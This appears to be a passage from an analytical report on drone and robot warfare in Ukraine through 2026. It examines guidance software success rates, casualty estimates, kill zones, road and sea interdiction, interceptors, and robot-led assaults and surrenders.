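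Bondar adds that one or two drones could now do what had previously taken eight or nine. This mostly restates the same estimate, because if each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a hit takes an average of 1/*p* drones, or 8.3 at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the pilot. Operators told Bondar that most cheap FPV missions succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, the software would multiply the chance of success by 1.4 to 2.7, less than the three- or fourfold improvement Bondar gives overall.

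Steckler puts the price of a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law at $300, nearly as much as a cheap FPV drone. At a 15 percent success rate, a $350 drone without the module costs about $2,300 per hit. With the module and a 75 percent success rate, each hit costs about $870. But a skilled pilot who succeeds 40 percent of the time needs only about $875 worth of drones per hit without the module. On these figures, the module saves money mainly for an army short of skilled pilots.

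The size of the effect is still uncertain, even with newer figures. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that accuracy rose from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. The lower range matches Bondar's figure for skilled pilots, and 80 percent is close to the top of Bondar's estimate, so this may not be an independent measurement. UNITED24 Media mentions success rates as high as 95 percent for AI-assisted interceptors in 2026, but that is a best case for a different task. A better test would have the same crews attack similar targets with the software on and off, but no such trial appears to be public.

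Terminal guidance was also rare at first. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and Bondar could confirm terminal guidance on only about 10,000 of them, or half a percent, though the true number may have been much higher. By August 2026, Steckler found that many FPV drones had some AI assistance, but that most were still only as effective as their pilots.

### The attack on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

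Steckler also wrote that "all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot", and that many require a crew. Reports from Kyiv four months later seemed to contradict this. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov said the drones were relying on their own guidance and target-finding systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

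Kyiv's defenders were jamming both satellite navigation and radio control, which seems to have cut off the drones' pilots without stopping the attack. Beskrestnov said a Shahed drone that loses remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel. This time Russia had used a different program, and the drones were striking more or less anywhere. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports Beskrestnov's warning that jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them.

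If Beskrestnov is right, software controlled the last part of each drone's flight, including where it came down. People had still chosen Kyiv, launched the drones and decided what the software should do when it lost its signals. It is less clear whether the software recognised particular kinds of object or dived at whatever was nearby. The jamming and scattered hits that Beskrestnov cited fit either explanation. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN had described Russian hardware that could find and classify targets, but that does not establish what each of the 29 drones did.

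A strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July left better evidence. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of a drone that exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Operators had directed it to the station. Its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose a target on the final stretch, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for remote control. Data on the computer included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

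Ukraine may have already attacked with drones that had no connection to an operator. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that ten such quadcopters had attacked near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said people later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his account is the only evidence for this attack.

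Steckler's statement is therefore too strong if it means that someone must steer every drone until it hits, but it fairly described ordinary practice. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reported in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. That month, Russia also went to considerable trouble to keep a human pilot in control of drones over Kyiv through the mesh network, which suggests that its commanders still preferred a pilot when they could get one.

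That may change with practice. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Russia was increasingly using automatic target detection over Kyiv. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), believes that Russia attacks in daylight partly to calibrate this software, and uses residents' footage to see what it hit.

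### What the software gets wrong

A small drone cannot carry much computing power. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for drone-sized computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene are far too slow for battle. Better sensors and processors add weight, use power and cost money, which makes them hard to justify on a drone that will fly only once.

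Fog, rain, smoke and darkness degrade the camera image. Even in good conditions, software may fail in places unlike those in its training data. Steckler compares drones with Waymo's driverless cars, which carry far larger sensors, work in familiar areas and have 500,000 hours of driving data, yet still need remote staff for difficult situations.

An enemy will also try to create unfamiliar scenes. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, and US Marines once fooled a surveillance system by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Bondar says AI can see through some disguises that deceive the human eye, but also lists decoys among its most pressing problems. Both can be true because developers can retrain the software to recognize a known decoy, but the enemy can then build a new one.

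Telling friend from foe is harder than recognising a vehicle, since both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and ordinary civilian cars. A destroyed truck can also look much like a working one. A thermal camera may show whether the engine has been running recently, but not who was driving.

Targeting mistakes matter most when valid targets are scarce. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles, five of them valid targets. If the software correctly flags 90 percent of the valid targets and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other vehicles, it will flag an average of 4.5 valid targets and 9.5 other vehicles. About two-thirds of the flagged vehicles would be wrong choices, even though the software classified 90 percent of all the vehicles correctly.

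Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even a 25 percent error rate matters little to an attacker with enough cheap drones. This is true only if the attacker does not care what the drones hit by mistake. An army trying to frighten a city may even find such errors useful, but an army defending its own towns cannot use software that makes them near its soldiers and civilians.

### Several drones for one operator

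Software that flies most of a mission frees the pilot to attend to other drones. In August 2026, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian heavy-bomber unit, was trying to save manpower by putting one operator in charge of a whole five-aircraft raid. A year earlier, Euromaidan Press (2025) had reported that pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once.

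How many drones one person can operate depends on how much attention each drone needs. Suppose a bomber drone flies for 30 minutes and software does everything except check the target and approve the drop, which takes the operator six minutes. One operator could then run five bombers, as long as no two needed attention at the same time. One operator could manage hundreds only if software also checked the targets or a commander was willing to skip that check.

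The drones in a true swarm coordinate themselves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes them as communicating with one another, dividing up tasks and avoiding collisions. People often call any group of drones under one operator a swarm, even though five bombers flying separate routes need not do any of this.

Euromaidan Press suggests that AI could eventually control swarms of hundreds of drones. It cites a warning by Ukraine's former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi that the first side to make a breakthrough might gain an insurmountable advantage in an era of autonomous war beginning around 2027. But The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. The company sells guidance for individual drones, so it has some interest in downplaying swarms. Still, Bondar found only small experiments in 2025, and Steckler considered the technology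 immature as late as August 2026.

Swarms also bring back a weakness that autonomy was supposed to remove, because drones that coordinate have to communicate, usually by radio, and an enemy can jam the signal. Autonomous drones that operate independently avoid this problem, though several may attack the same truck. Large numbers of them could therefore become dangerous well before swarms work, and McAuliffe considers hundreds or thousands of them on a battlefield plausible within a few years.

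### Which human jobs remain

Autonomy first reduces the need for a pilot's manual skill. Software can hold a course through jamming and steer the last few hundred metres, and Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use it in a day or less. Software also replaces some people who watch video or listen to recordings. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes and analyses intercepted conversations, told Bondar that it cuts human labour by about 99 percent.

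In the strikes on Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, software took over only the final choice of target from the pilot. People still decide what an attack is for and which places to hit. They also have to plan the route, set the rules for choosing targets and judge afterwards whether to strike again.

Autonomy also creates new work. Volunteers upload and label many of the images that Ukrainian developers use to train the software, and engineers have to retrain it as the enemy changes its camouflage. Fitting one company's target-recognition kit to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month, partly because each model needs manual adjustments.

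Hardly any of this reduces the manual work. If each bomber needs a pilot and three other people to arm, launch and repair it, having one pilot fly five bombers eliminates only four of the 20 jobs.

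## What drones destroy and which movements they stop

At the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine, artillery inflicted about 80 percent of casualties, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits*. Drones have since overtaken artillery, but published estimates of their share of casualties range from 60 to almost 98 percent.

### Why the casualty figures differ

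The lowest estimate is in *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), an article by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine that promotes the country's drone makers. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), by the Constitution Protection Bureau, one of Latvia's intelligence services, gives a range for both armies. Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia’s losses in March* (2026) relays figures from President Zelenskyy. The highest estimate is in *August in Ukraine* (2026) by Burke, who heard it from an unnamed Ukrainian defence source.

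| Share | Weapons | Losses counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | FPV drones | Russian army "losses" | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| 70–80% | All drones | Killed and wounded in both armies | Constitution Protection Bureau |
| Up to 90% | FPV drones | Russian casualties, mid-2026 | Euromaidan Press |
| 96% | All drones | Russians killed or seriously wounded on video, March 2026 | Euromaidan Press |
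| 97.8% | All drones | Russian battlefield casualties | Burke |

The estimates that FPV drones cause 60 percent of casualties and that drones of all kinds cause 70 to 80 percent could both be right, because heavy bomber drones and small camera drones that drop grenades also kill soldiers. Euromaidan Press's figure of 90 percent from FPV drones alone is harder to reconcile with either estimate. The outlet gives no source for it and may be using "FPV" loosely for any small drone.

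Some percentages cited alongside these are shares of targets destroyed or strikes carried out, not of casualties. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, credited drones with nearly 85 percent of the targets destroyed at the front but 70–80 percent of Russian casualties. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), drones carry out about 90 percent of strikes, most of which hit equipment and other objects.

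The 96 percent figure covers only casualties that Ukraine has on video, of which drones caused 33,988 in March and artillery and other weapons caused 1,363. The share was the same over the previous winter, when drones caused 88,898 of 92,475 casualties (Levytska, 2026, *Drones wiped out nearly 89,000 Russian troops over winter*). Counting by video favours drones because their crews routinely film their attacks, whereas a shell that lands in a wood at night may wound soldiers without being filmed.

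Ukrainian units also have a reason to report drone hits, because each verified strike earns them points they can exchange for drones, ground robots and jammers. The winter figures came from this reward programme, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine says drones responsible for majority of Russian losses during winter operations*. The programme requires video, which makes it hard to invent a hit, but two crews could claim the same soldier, and the ministry's announcements don't explain how its staff remove duplicates.

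Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said drones hit almost 28,000 Russian soldiers in June 2026, and the General Staff put total Russian casualties that month at 39,490. That makes the drone share roughly 71 percent, close to the Latvian figure. The true share could be higher, because the drone count leaves out anyone hit off camera and the General Staff's total may include lighter wounds. The General Staff's long-run total is at least plausible, since Kyiv Independent's *Over 236,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026) cites a similar estimate from CSIS.

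Medical evidence avoids the problem with video, although there is little of it. The military analyst Rob Lee said in an interview on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that the head surgeon of a Ukrainian corps near Pokrovsk had told him small arms caused an estimated 2 percent of the corps' casualties. Shells, mines and glide bombs, as well as drones, could account for the rest. A couple of Ukrainian brigade commanders told Lee that drones caused all of their brigades' casualties, which is probably an exaggeration.

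The Latvian range is the safest to use because, although Latvia strongly supports Ukraine, its intelligence service has no drones to sell and applied the same figure to both armies. The service did not publish a method, so its range may agree with other estimates only because everyone is repeating the same one.

### How many drones it takes to cause a casualty

Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and that Ukraine launched 50 percent more, or about 450,000. The ratio comes from Syrskyi, who gave it at a briefing that month, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026). If drones caused 90 percent of that month's roughly 39,300 Russian casualties, the number of drones per casualty was

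450,000 ÷ (0.9 × 39,300) ≈ 13

Syrskyi's own totals, in *UAVs carried out more than 437,000 combat missions in June*, give about 16 missions per casualty. Ukraine can hardly have launched 450,000 FPV drones in a month when all its aerial drones together flew 437,000 missions, unless the two counts define a launch and a mission differently.

Either ratio makes drones look less effective against people than they are, because most drones attack other targets. Of the 200,000 targets that Ukrainian drones hit in June, about 14 percent were soldiers. The rest included vehicles, guns, radars and other drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that at least 30 percent of strikes prioritise personnel, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. If 30 percent of the June missions went after soldiers, each casualty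 took about five of those missions.

Thirteen drones at $350 each cost about $4,550, which is very little for a modern army. But launching 450,000 drones a month requires connecting a battery and fitting a charge about 15,000 times a day.

### The kill zone

Drones also affect soldiers they never hit. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) uses the term "kill zone" for the area near the front where so many drones watch and attack that any person or vehicle entering is at high risk. Ukrainian sources in ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) put its depth at 500 metres to two kilometres in 2024 and at least 10 kilometres by August 2025. One Ukrainian soldier said a vehicle within five kilometres of the front was "as good as finished".

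One Ukrainian team in 2024–25 could need 15 minutes to get an attack drone to a target, even in good conditions. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 10 kilometres in that time, so it might get through before the drone arrives.

Russia shortened the delay by placing drones in advance. A "sleeper" drone lands on a roof or beside a road and switches to low power, where it can wait for several weeks. Its pilot wakes it when a vehicle approaches. Most electronic detectors miss it because its fibre-optic link gives off no radio signal.

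Fibre-optic cables also let drones hit vehicles in forests. Trees weaken radio signals, so Ukrainian trucks had been fairly safe on the roads of the Serebryanske Forest until Russian fibre-optic drones began to hit them. Some cables snagged, but enough drones got through to disrupt supplies. Over spring and summer 2025, the range of these drones grew from about seven kilometres to about 20.

Drones can stop regular traffic even if the risk on each trip is not very high. If they hit one truck in ten on each run, a truck has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten runs. An army can accept a one-in-ten risk for an urgent delivery but not for daily supplies of food and water.

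Soldiers therefore walk, and near Dobropillya in 2025, Ukrainians were carrying supplies up to 14 kilometres on foot. By May 2026, Lee knew of infantry walking as far as 25 kilometres to their positions, sometimes over several days, and waiting for bad weather to keep the drones away. Some then stayed underground for six or nine months because drones made it too dangerous to replace them. They could stay that long because heavy drones dropped nearly all their food, water and ammunition.

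### Closing roads without occupying them

Farther behind the front, drones attack the roads that supply it. Military writers call this interdiction. Interdiction used to require aircraft or missiles that could destroy a bridge or crater a highway. In 2025, Russian drones began to have a similar effect by hitting traffic on the roads.

On 16 July 2025, Ukraine temporarily banned civilians from stretches of the T0514 highway, which runs 25 to 54 kilometres behind the front. The head of the regional administration said that Russian drones "fully control" it, and workers put up nets to catch the drones. On another road near Pokrovsk, the T0515, drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day, so Ukrainian soldiers carried supplies forward on foot.

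Russia later struck further behind the front and attacked more kinds of transport. In January 2026 it used drones with Starlink terminals to hit vehicles on the E-50 between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Some of its targets were more than 70 kilometres behind the front. Four Shahed drones also struck a miners' bus near the road, killing at least 12 people. Strikes on railways had tripled since July 2025, and in November Ukraine suspended trains to Slovyansk and Kramatorsk, two of its main fortress cities.

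Drones can make a bridge unusable more easily than they can destroy it. In December 2025, Russia attacked a bridge at Mayaky, on the route from Odesa to Romania and Moldova. Commentators on both sides thought drones had scattered small mines across the bridge and a ballistic missile had then hit the repair crews. Beskrestnov judged that these weapons could not have brought the bridge down, which suggests Russia mainly wanted to stop people from crossing or repairing it.

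By spring 2026, Ukraine had the more effective drone campaign. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) describes the Hornet, a drone that costs about $5,000 and can carry a five-kilogram warhead up to 200 kilometres. Hornet crews were hunting trucks around Mariupol, as far as 160 kilometres behind the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 2,000 russian artillery systems destroyed or disabled in June* (2026) reports 12,878 Russian vehicles destroyed or damaged in June, up from 8,612 in May.

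A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved its depots from 60–80 kilometres behind the front to 100–120 kilometres. The longer drive reduces deliveries to the front even if drones hit no trucks. Moving a depot from 70 to 110 kilometres away lengthens the round trip from 140 to 220 kilometres, so if driving takes up most of the time, the same trucks deliver about a third less.

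Outsiders can confirm only some of this activity. Syrskyi claimed about 3,400 medium-range strikes in June, while ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) found evidence of at least 303. ISW relies on public sources such as geolocated footage, and most strikes on individual trucks probably leave no public trace, but the gap is still large. Some evidence suggests the campaign worked. A Ukrainian military spokesman said Russian units in Kharkiv and Sumy regions were rationing fuel for generators and carrying supplies on foot during assaults.

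Drones have become better able to destroy bridges since 2025, when ISW wrote that neither side's drones could carry enough explosive to destroy a bridge or highway. The Ukrainian FP-2 carries a warhead of about 107 kilograms, and footage from July 2026 shows a destroyed bridge on the Rostov–Crimea highway after reported strikes by FP-2s and the related FP-1.

### How much drones slowed the Russian advance

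ISW calculated that Russian forces seized or infiltrated about 30 square kilometres in June 2026, compared with 481 in June 2025. The total for the first half of the year fell from 2,190 square kilometres in 2025 to 623 in 2026. Russian casualties per square kilometre rose from 68 in June 2025 to 1,298 in June 2026.

The June 2026 figure is high partly because the area is small, and it depends on which map is used. The Russian mapping project Slivochny Kapriz credits Russia with any place where someone has spotted its soldiers, which came to 112 square kilometres in June, or about 350 casualties per square kilometre. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* (2026) reports a steadier comparison by Radio Svoboda, which found 85 casualties per square kilometre in 2025 and 290 in 2026. All these calculations use Ukrainian estimates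 of Russian losses, but even the Russian maps show a sharp slowdown.

Drones were one cause among several. Russia lost Starlink in February, its recruits were poorly trained, and Ukraine reorganised its brigades under new corps headquarters. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a commentator from the British defence institute credits better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery more than the drones themselves.

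Drones can also help the attacker. ISW judged that Russian drone attacks on supply roads had helped Russia advance near Pokrovsk in 2025 by cutting off Ukrainian positions and opening gaps between them. Russian infantry still had to walk into the gaps. The Latvian report concludes that drones make small-scale fighting more fluid but a major breakthrough less likely for either side.

Some Russian soldiers still get through the kill zone. Russia now often sends forward groups of two to six soldiers on foot. A Ukrainian drone operator told Radio Svoboda that only one in 15 survives, but that his unit had recently missed some motorcyclists hiding among the trees. He said it was impossible to stop the advance entirely.

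### Driving a fleet out of the western Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the invasion, so it has used drones to deny Russia the use of waters that Ukraine could not occupy itself. Its sea drones are low, fast boats full of explosives, which pilots steer by video into a ship's hull. In February and March 2024 they sank three Russian vessels: the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. By then Russia had moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk, on the eastern shore of the Black Sea.

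Missiles did much of the damage to Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They sank its flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022 and hit its headquarters and dry dock in Sevastopol in September 2023. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's losses in Ukraine as of June 9* (2026) gives the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 33 warships and boats and two submarines, but does not separate losses to missiles from losses to sea drones.

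As a result, merchant ships could use Ukraine's ports again. Russia left an agreement protecting grain exports in July 2023, and Ukraine opened its own shipping corridor along the western coast the following month. Ukraine only had to make it too dangerous for Russian warships to come close enough to enforce a blockade, and did not need to hold the water as an army holds a town.

Denial works particularly well against a fleet because ships are few, expensive and hard to replace, and they cannot hide on open water. Soldiers can hide in cellars, and others can replace them. The Russian fleet could still fire cruise missiles at Ukraine from further away, and Russia began using Lancet attack drones against Ukrainian sea drones more than 50 kilometres out.

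Ukraine has since extended its attacks to small vessels in the Sea of Azov and around the Kerch Strait, mostly using aerial drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *In July, Russia lost almost 31,000 troops* (2026) counts a record 236 boats hit that month and claims that drones "control" the sea routes there. Russian boats were evidently still using those routes, since so many were hit.

### A drone operator's case against FPV drones

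Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and left disillusioned. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that 43 percent of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate was between 20 and 30 percent if missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming are included.

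Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. In another 10 percent or so, the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to explode. Ukrainian jammers and interference from other drones accounted for about 3 percent each. A quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off, so the team often stripped them for parts.

Jajcay also questioned the value of the successful strikes. Most hit something that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck. Fewer than one sortie in ten did something only an FPV drone could do, such as flying into a shelter. Each sortie cost about $500 and took 15 minutes, while a good mortar crew could fire within five minutes using shells that cost less than $100. He advised NATO armies to invest in mortars and a smaller number of better drones.

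The price comparison leaves out how often mortars miss. At a 43 percent success rate, each FPV hit costs about $1,160. Mortars at $100 a shell are cheaper only if they need fewer than about 12 shells per hit, and Jajcay doesn't say how many they need. Unlike a mortar shell, an FPV drone can also follow a moving truck.

Some of his objections are weaker now. His team never struck anything beyond the range of artillery, but by 2026 cheap drones were regularly destroying trucks 50 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance have made jamming less effective. However, the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable rose from about $300 to $2,500, several times the price of a basic FPV drone.

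Jajcay's success rate may still be roughly right. In June 2026, Ukrainian drones hit 200,000 targets in 437,000 missions, a rate of 46 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one bomber can hit several targets in a mission and Jajcay counted only FPV drones. But they suggest that drones came to dominate the front without becoming very reliable, because Ukraine launched so many that it could tolerate losing more than half.

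### Bad weather, artillery and tanks

Jajcay's complaint about weather has held up better. Wind, rain, snow and fog can ground small drones, and infantry deliberately move in those conditions. Darkness hides soldiers less well than it did from Jajcay's team, which had few drones with night vision. Lee notes that thermal cameras work better in the cold and that bare trees give less cover. Russian infiltration became harder in winter, despite the long nights.

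Artillery can fire in almost any weather. One Ukrainian officer told a group that included Burke that drones can be used only in narrow windows, but "artillery works all the time." Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi says Ukraine halved Russia's rate of advance* (2026) reports that Ukrainian artillery carried out more than 456,000 fire missions in the first half of 2026, or about 76,000 a month. Drones flew 437,000 missions in June. A single fire mission may involve many shells, so comparing missions understates how much Ukraine still relies on its guns.

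Tanks are also harder to destroy than videos of burning ones suggest. Experts told Burke that a modern tank can take 10 to 20 FPV hits before it is out of action, and that one survived more than 50. But twenty drones at $350 each cost only $7,000, and a tank that survives may have lost its tracks or sights, or its crew may have lost their nerve.

Drones have kept many tanks out of battle without destroying them, so whether armies still send tanks forward is a better measure of drones' effect than tank losses. Ukraine's General Staff counted 3,678 Russian tanks lost in 2024 and 1,813 in 2025, and losses are on course for about 1,180 in 2026. Euromaidan Press attributes the fall to Russia keeping its tanks back rather than to a shortage, since its tank force is now larger than before the war. Soldiers instead cross the kill zone on foot, on motorcycles or in civilian cars.

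Civilian analysts and senior officers told Burke that drones still only support ground troops and armour. This is compatible with drones causing most of the casualties, because an army may need infantry to hold a position even if they rarely fire their weapons.

### Drones against drones

The most direct threat to drones is now other drones. Interceptor crews usually track a target by radar, fly a small, fast drone towards it and use a camera to steer the final approach. Jajcay's 2025 account does not mention interceptor drones, but a year later they were a large part of Ukraine's air defence.

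On 13 and 14 May 2026, Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force said it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them (94 percent). Beskrestnov credited interceptors with about 30 percent of the attack drones shot down. One interceptor, the Sting, destroyed more than 300. Even if each kill took three Stings, together they would cost about a fifth of the $35,000 price of the most basic Shahed. But 94 drones still got through, enough to seriously damage a city or power grid.

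Interception is harder near the front because the targets are smaller, cheaper and far more numerous. Ukraine reported shooting down a record 54,870 quadcopters and fixed-wing drones in July. Russia had launched about 301,000 FPV drones in June. Even if launches had stayed level in July and every drone shot down had been an FPV, more than 80 percent of the FPVs would have escaped interception.

Interceptors do more harm by destroying reconnaissance drones than by destroying strike drones. One reconnaissance crew may find targets for many strike crews, who cannot attack what nobody has seen. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian interceptors brought down thousands of Russia's medium-sized reconnaissance drones and badly hampered its surveillance of the battlefield. An army that intercepts reconnaissance drones well can reopen some of its own roads while keeping the enemy's closed.

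## Taking ground, holding it and capturing people with robots

Ukraine reopened its sea lanes without occupying the water, but armies have long maintained that only infantry can take and hold ground. The American admiral J. C. Wylie argued in *Military Strategy* (1967) that a war is finally settled by a man with a gun standing on the spot. The idea has survived the arrival of ground robots. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) opens with a line from an October article about Ukraine's machines, "Infantry wins wars, but we protect our infantry", meaning that the robots go first and the soldiers follow.

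Taking and holding ground involves several different jobs, and only some of them need hands.

| Task | Hands needed? | Main difficulty for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | No | Mud, craters, trenches and enemy drones |
| Clearing it | Not to kill or drive out defenders, but usually to check that nobody is left | Doors, ladders, rubble and booby traps |
| Watching it | No | Bad weather and anything under a roof |
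| Repelling attackers | Only to reload, recharge and repair | Running out of ammunition or losing its link |
| Searching and detaining people | Yes, unless they cooperate | Hidden weapons, and people who resist or cannot walk |
| Governing residents | Yes, for much of the work | Nearly everything that happens indoors |

### The Khartiia assault of December 2024

The best-documented robot assault is Ukraine's Khartiia brigade's attack north of Kharkiv. Charter97's *‘Charter’ Carries Out First Fully Robotic Operation Against Russian Federation Military* (2024) dates it to early December 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) also mentions it. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, written in April 2026, wrongly dates it to "December last year", meaning 2025.

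The target was a fortified Russian position beside a forest near the village of Lyptsi. According to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), the brigade's commander gave several units one week to organise an attack without infantry. They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead. A staff officer said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* that planners had to map exact routes for the ground robots and update them almost daily, because a single rainstorm could change the terrain.

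The attack took one or two hours. Ground robots packed with explosives drove at the defences while another robot fired a machine gun from a turret. FPV drones, one of them carrying an assault rifle, attacked from above along with heavy bombers. One explosion knocked down enough of the forest to expose the whole position to the drones overhead. Russian soldiers fired mortars and small arms at the machines, and Russian FPV drones dived at them, but a Khartiia sergeant said enemy fire destroyed none. Two robots got stuck in mud, including the one with the turret, which was on its way back.

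Accounts differ on how many machines took part. An officer told The Counteroffensive that fewer than 100 people launched around 30 drones, while The Wall Street Journal reported about 50 in the air alone. Each machine had its own pilot. On the lower count, there were up to three people per machine, including planners and support staff, so the attack kept people out of danger but still needed many of them.

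Infantry moved in as soon as the ground robots had finished, and Ukraine still held the position two months later. A brigade spokesman told the Journal that the soldiers found Russian bodies there. Nobody reported any prisoners. The Journal watched video of the assault, but the brigade supplied the video and nearly every other detail. If the account is right, the machines reached the position and killed or drove out its defenders, and people then checked and held it.

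### How soldiers surrender to machines

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and prisoners using only machines. According to The Kyiv Independent (2025), FPV drones and explosive ground robots first destroyed Russian bunkers in Kharkiv region. When another robot approached a damaged dugout, the survivors wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that aerial drones then guided two men to Ukrainian lines, and that the position had withstood two earlier assaults by neighbouring units. Ukrainian infantry entered only after the surrender, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

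The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), apparently describing the same operation, reported 17 prisoners and said the robot had broadcast an order to surrender or die. The brigade's figure of two is safer, since the brigade had no obvious reason to understate its success.

The clearest footage shows three Russians surrendering to a ground robot with a machine gun near Lyman, in Donetsk region, in January 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) describes them approaching one at a time, removing their gear and lying down beside the machine. The article calls the robot autonomous, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as remotely piloted. The video came from the robot's manufacturer, which has an interest in publicising it.

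Capturing a man who resists normally takes several pairs of hands. Someone has to drag him out of the dugout, take his rifle, check his clothes for grenades, tie his wrists and march him away. When a robot makes the capture, the threatened person supplies the dexterity that the machine lacks. The prisoners near Lyman came out, disarmed themselves and lay where the operator could see them. This is Schelling's come-along hold applied from several kilometres away, with a machine gun in place of the twisted arm.

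A flying drone with a loudspeaker can produce the same result. In July 2026 three Russians followed one to Ukrainian positions on the Pokrovsk front, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme also lets Russian soldiers arrange by text message to meet a drone and follow it out. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, reported in June 2026 that a Russian drone had led a surrendering Ukrainian soldier to Russian lines.

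The captor cannot always make surrendering safer than staying put. In January 2026 four Russians left a dugout on orders from a Ukrainian drone's loudspeaker. A Russian FPV drone struck them as they walked, and two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026). Soldiers who have seen video of such a strike may decide to stay in the dugout.

The method also depends on the prisoner being able to move on his own. A ground robot can carry someone, as one did with a captured Russian near Lyman in ArmyInform's *The Prisoner Even Thanks Us* (2026), but an unconscious man cannot climb aboard. The operator also cannot check by touch whether a prisoner has kept a grenade. Making him strip off his gear and lie down reduces that risk, and distance protects the operator, but the people who take custody still have to search him. UNITED24 Media describes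 drone crews watching and directing prisoners until ground forces could reach them.

Prisoners are also harder to keep when they don't cooperate. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones trapped the Russians escorting two captured Ukrainians, and the captives got away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *No infantry needed. Ukrainian robots, for first time, capture Russian position* (2026). A drone guarding the two men could have threatened to kill them, but it could not have physically restrained them.

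Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 Russians surrendered to unmanned systems during the winter of 2025–26. By Ukraine's count, drones killed or seriously wounded nearly 900 Russians that winter for each one who surrendered. Drone forces therefore kill and wound far more often than they capture, but this doesn't show that soldiers usually refuse to surrender, because most FPV drones strike without offering the chance. Armies also tend to publish only successful surrenders, so there is no way to tell how often soldiers ignore loudspeaker appeals.

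### The position Zelensky said machines had taken

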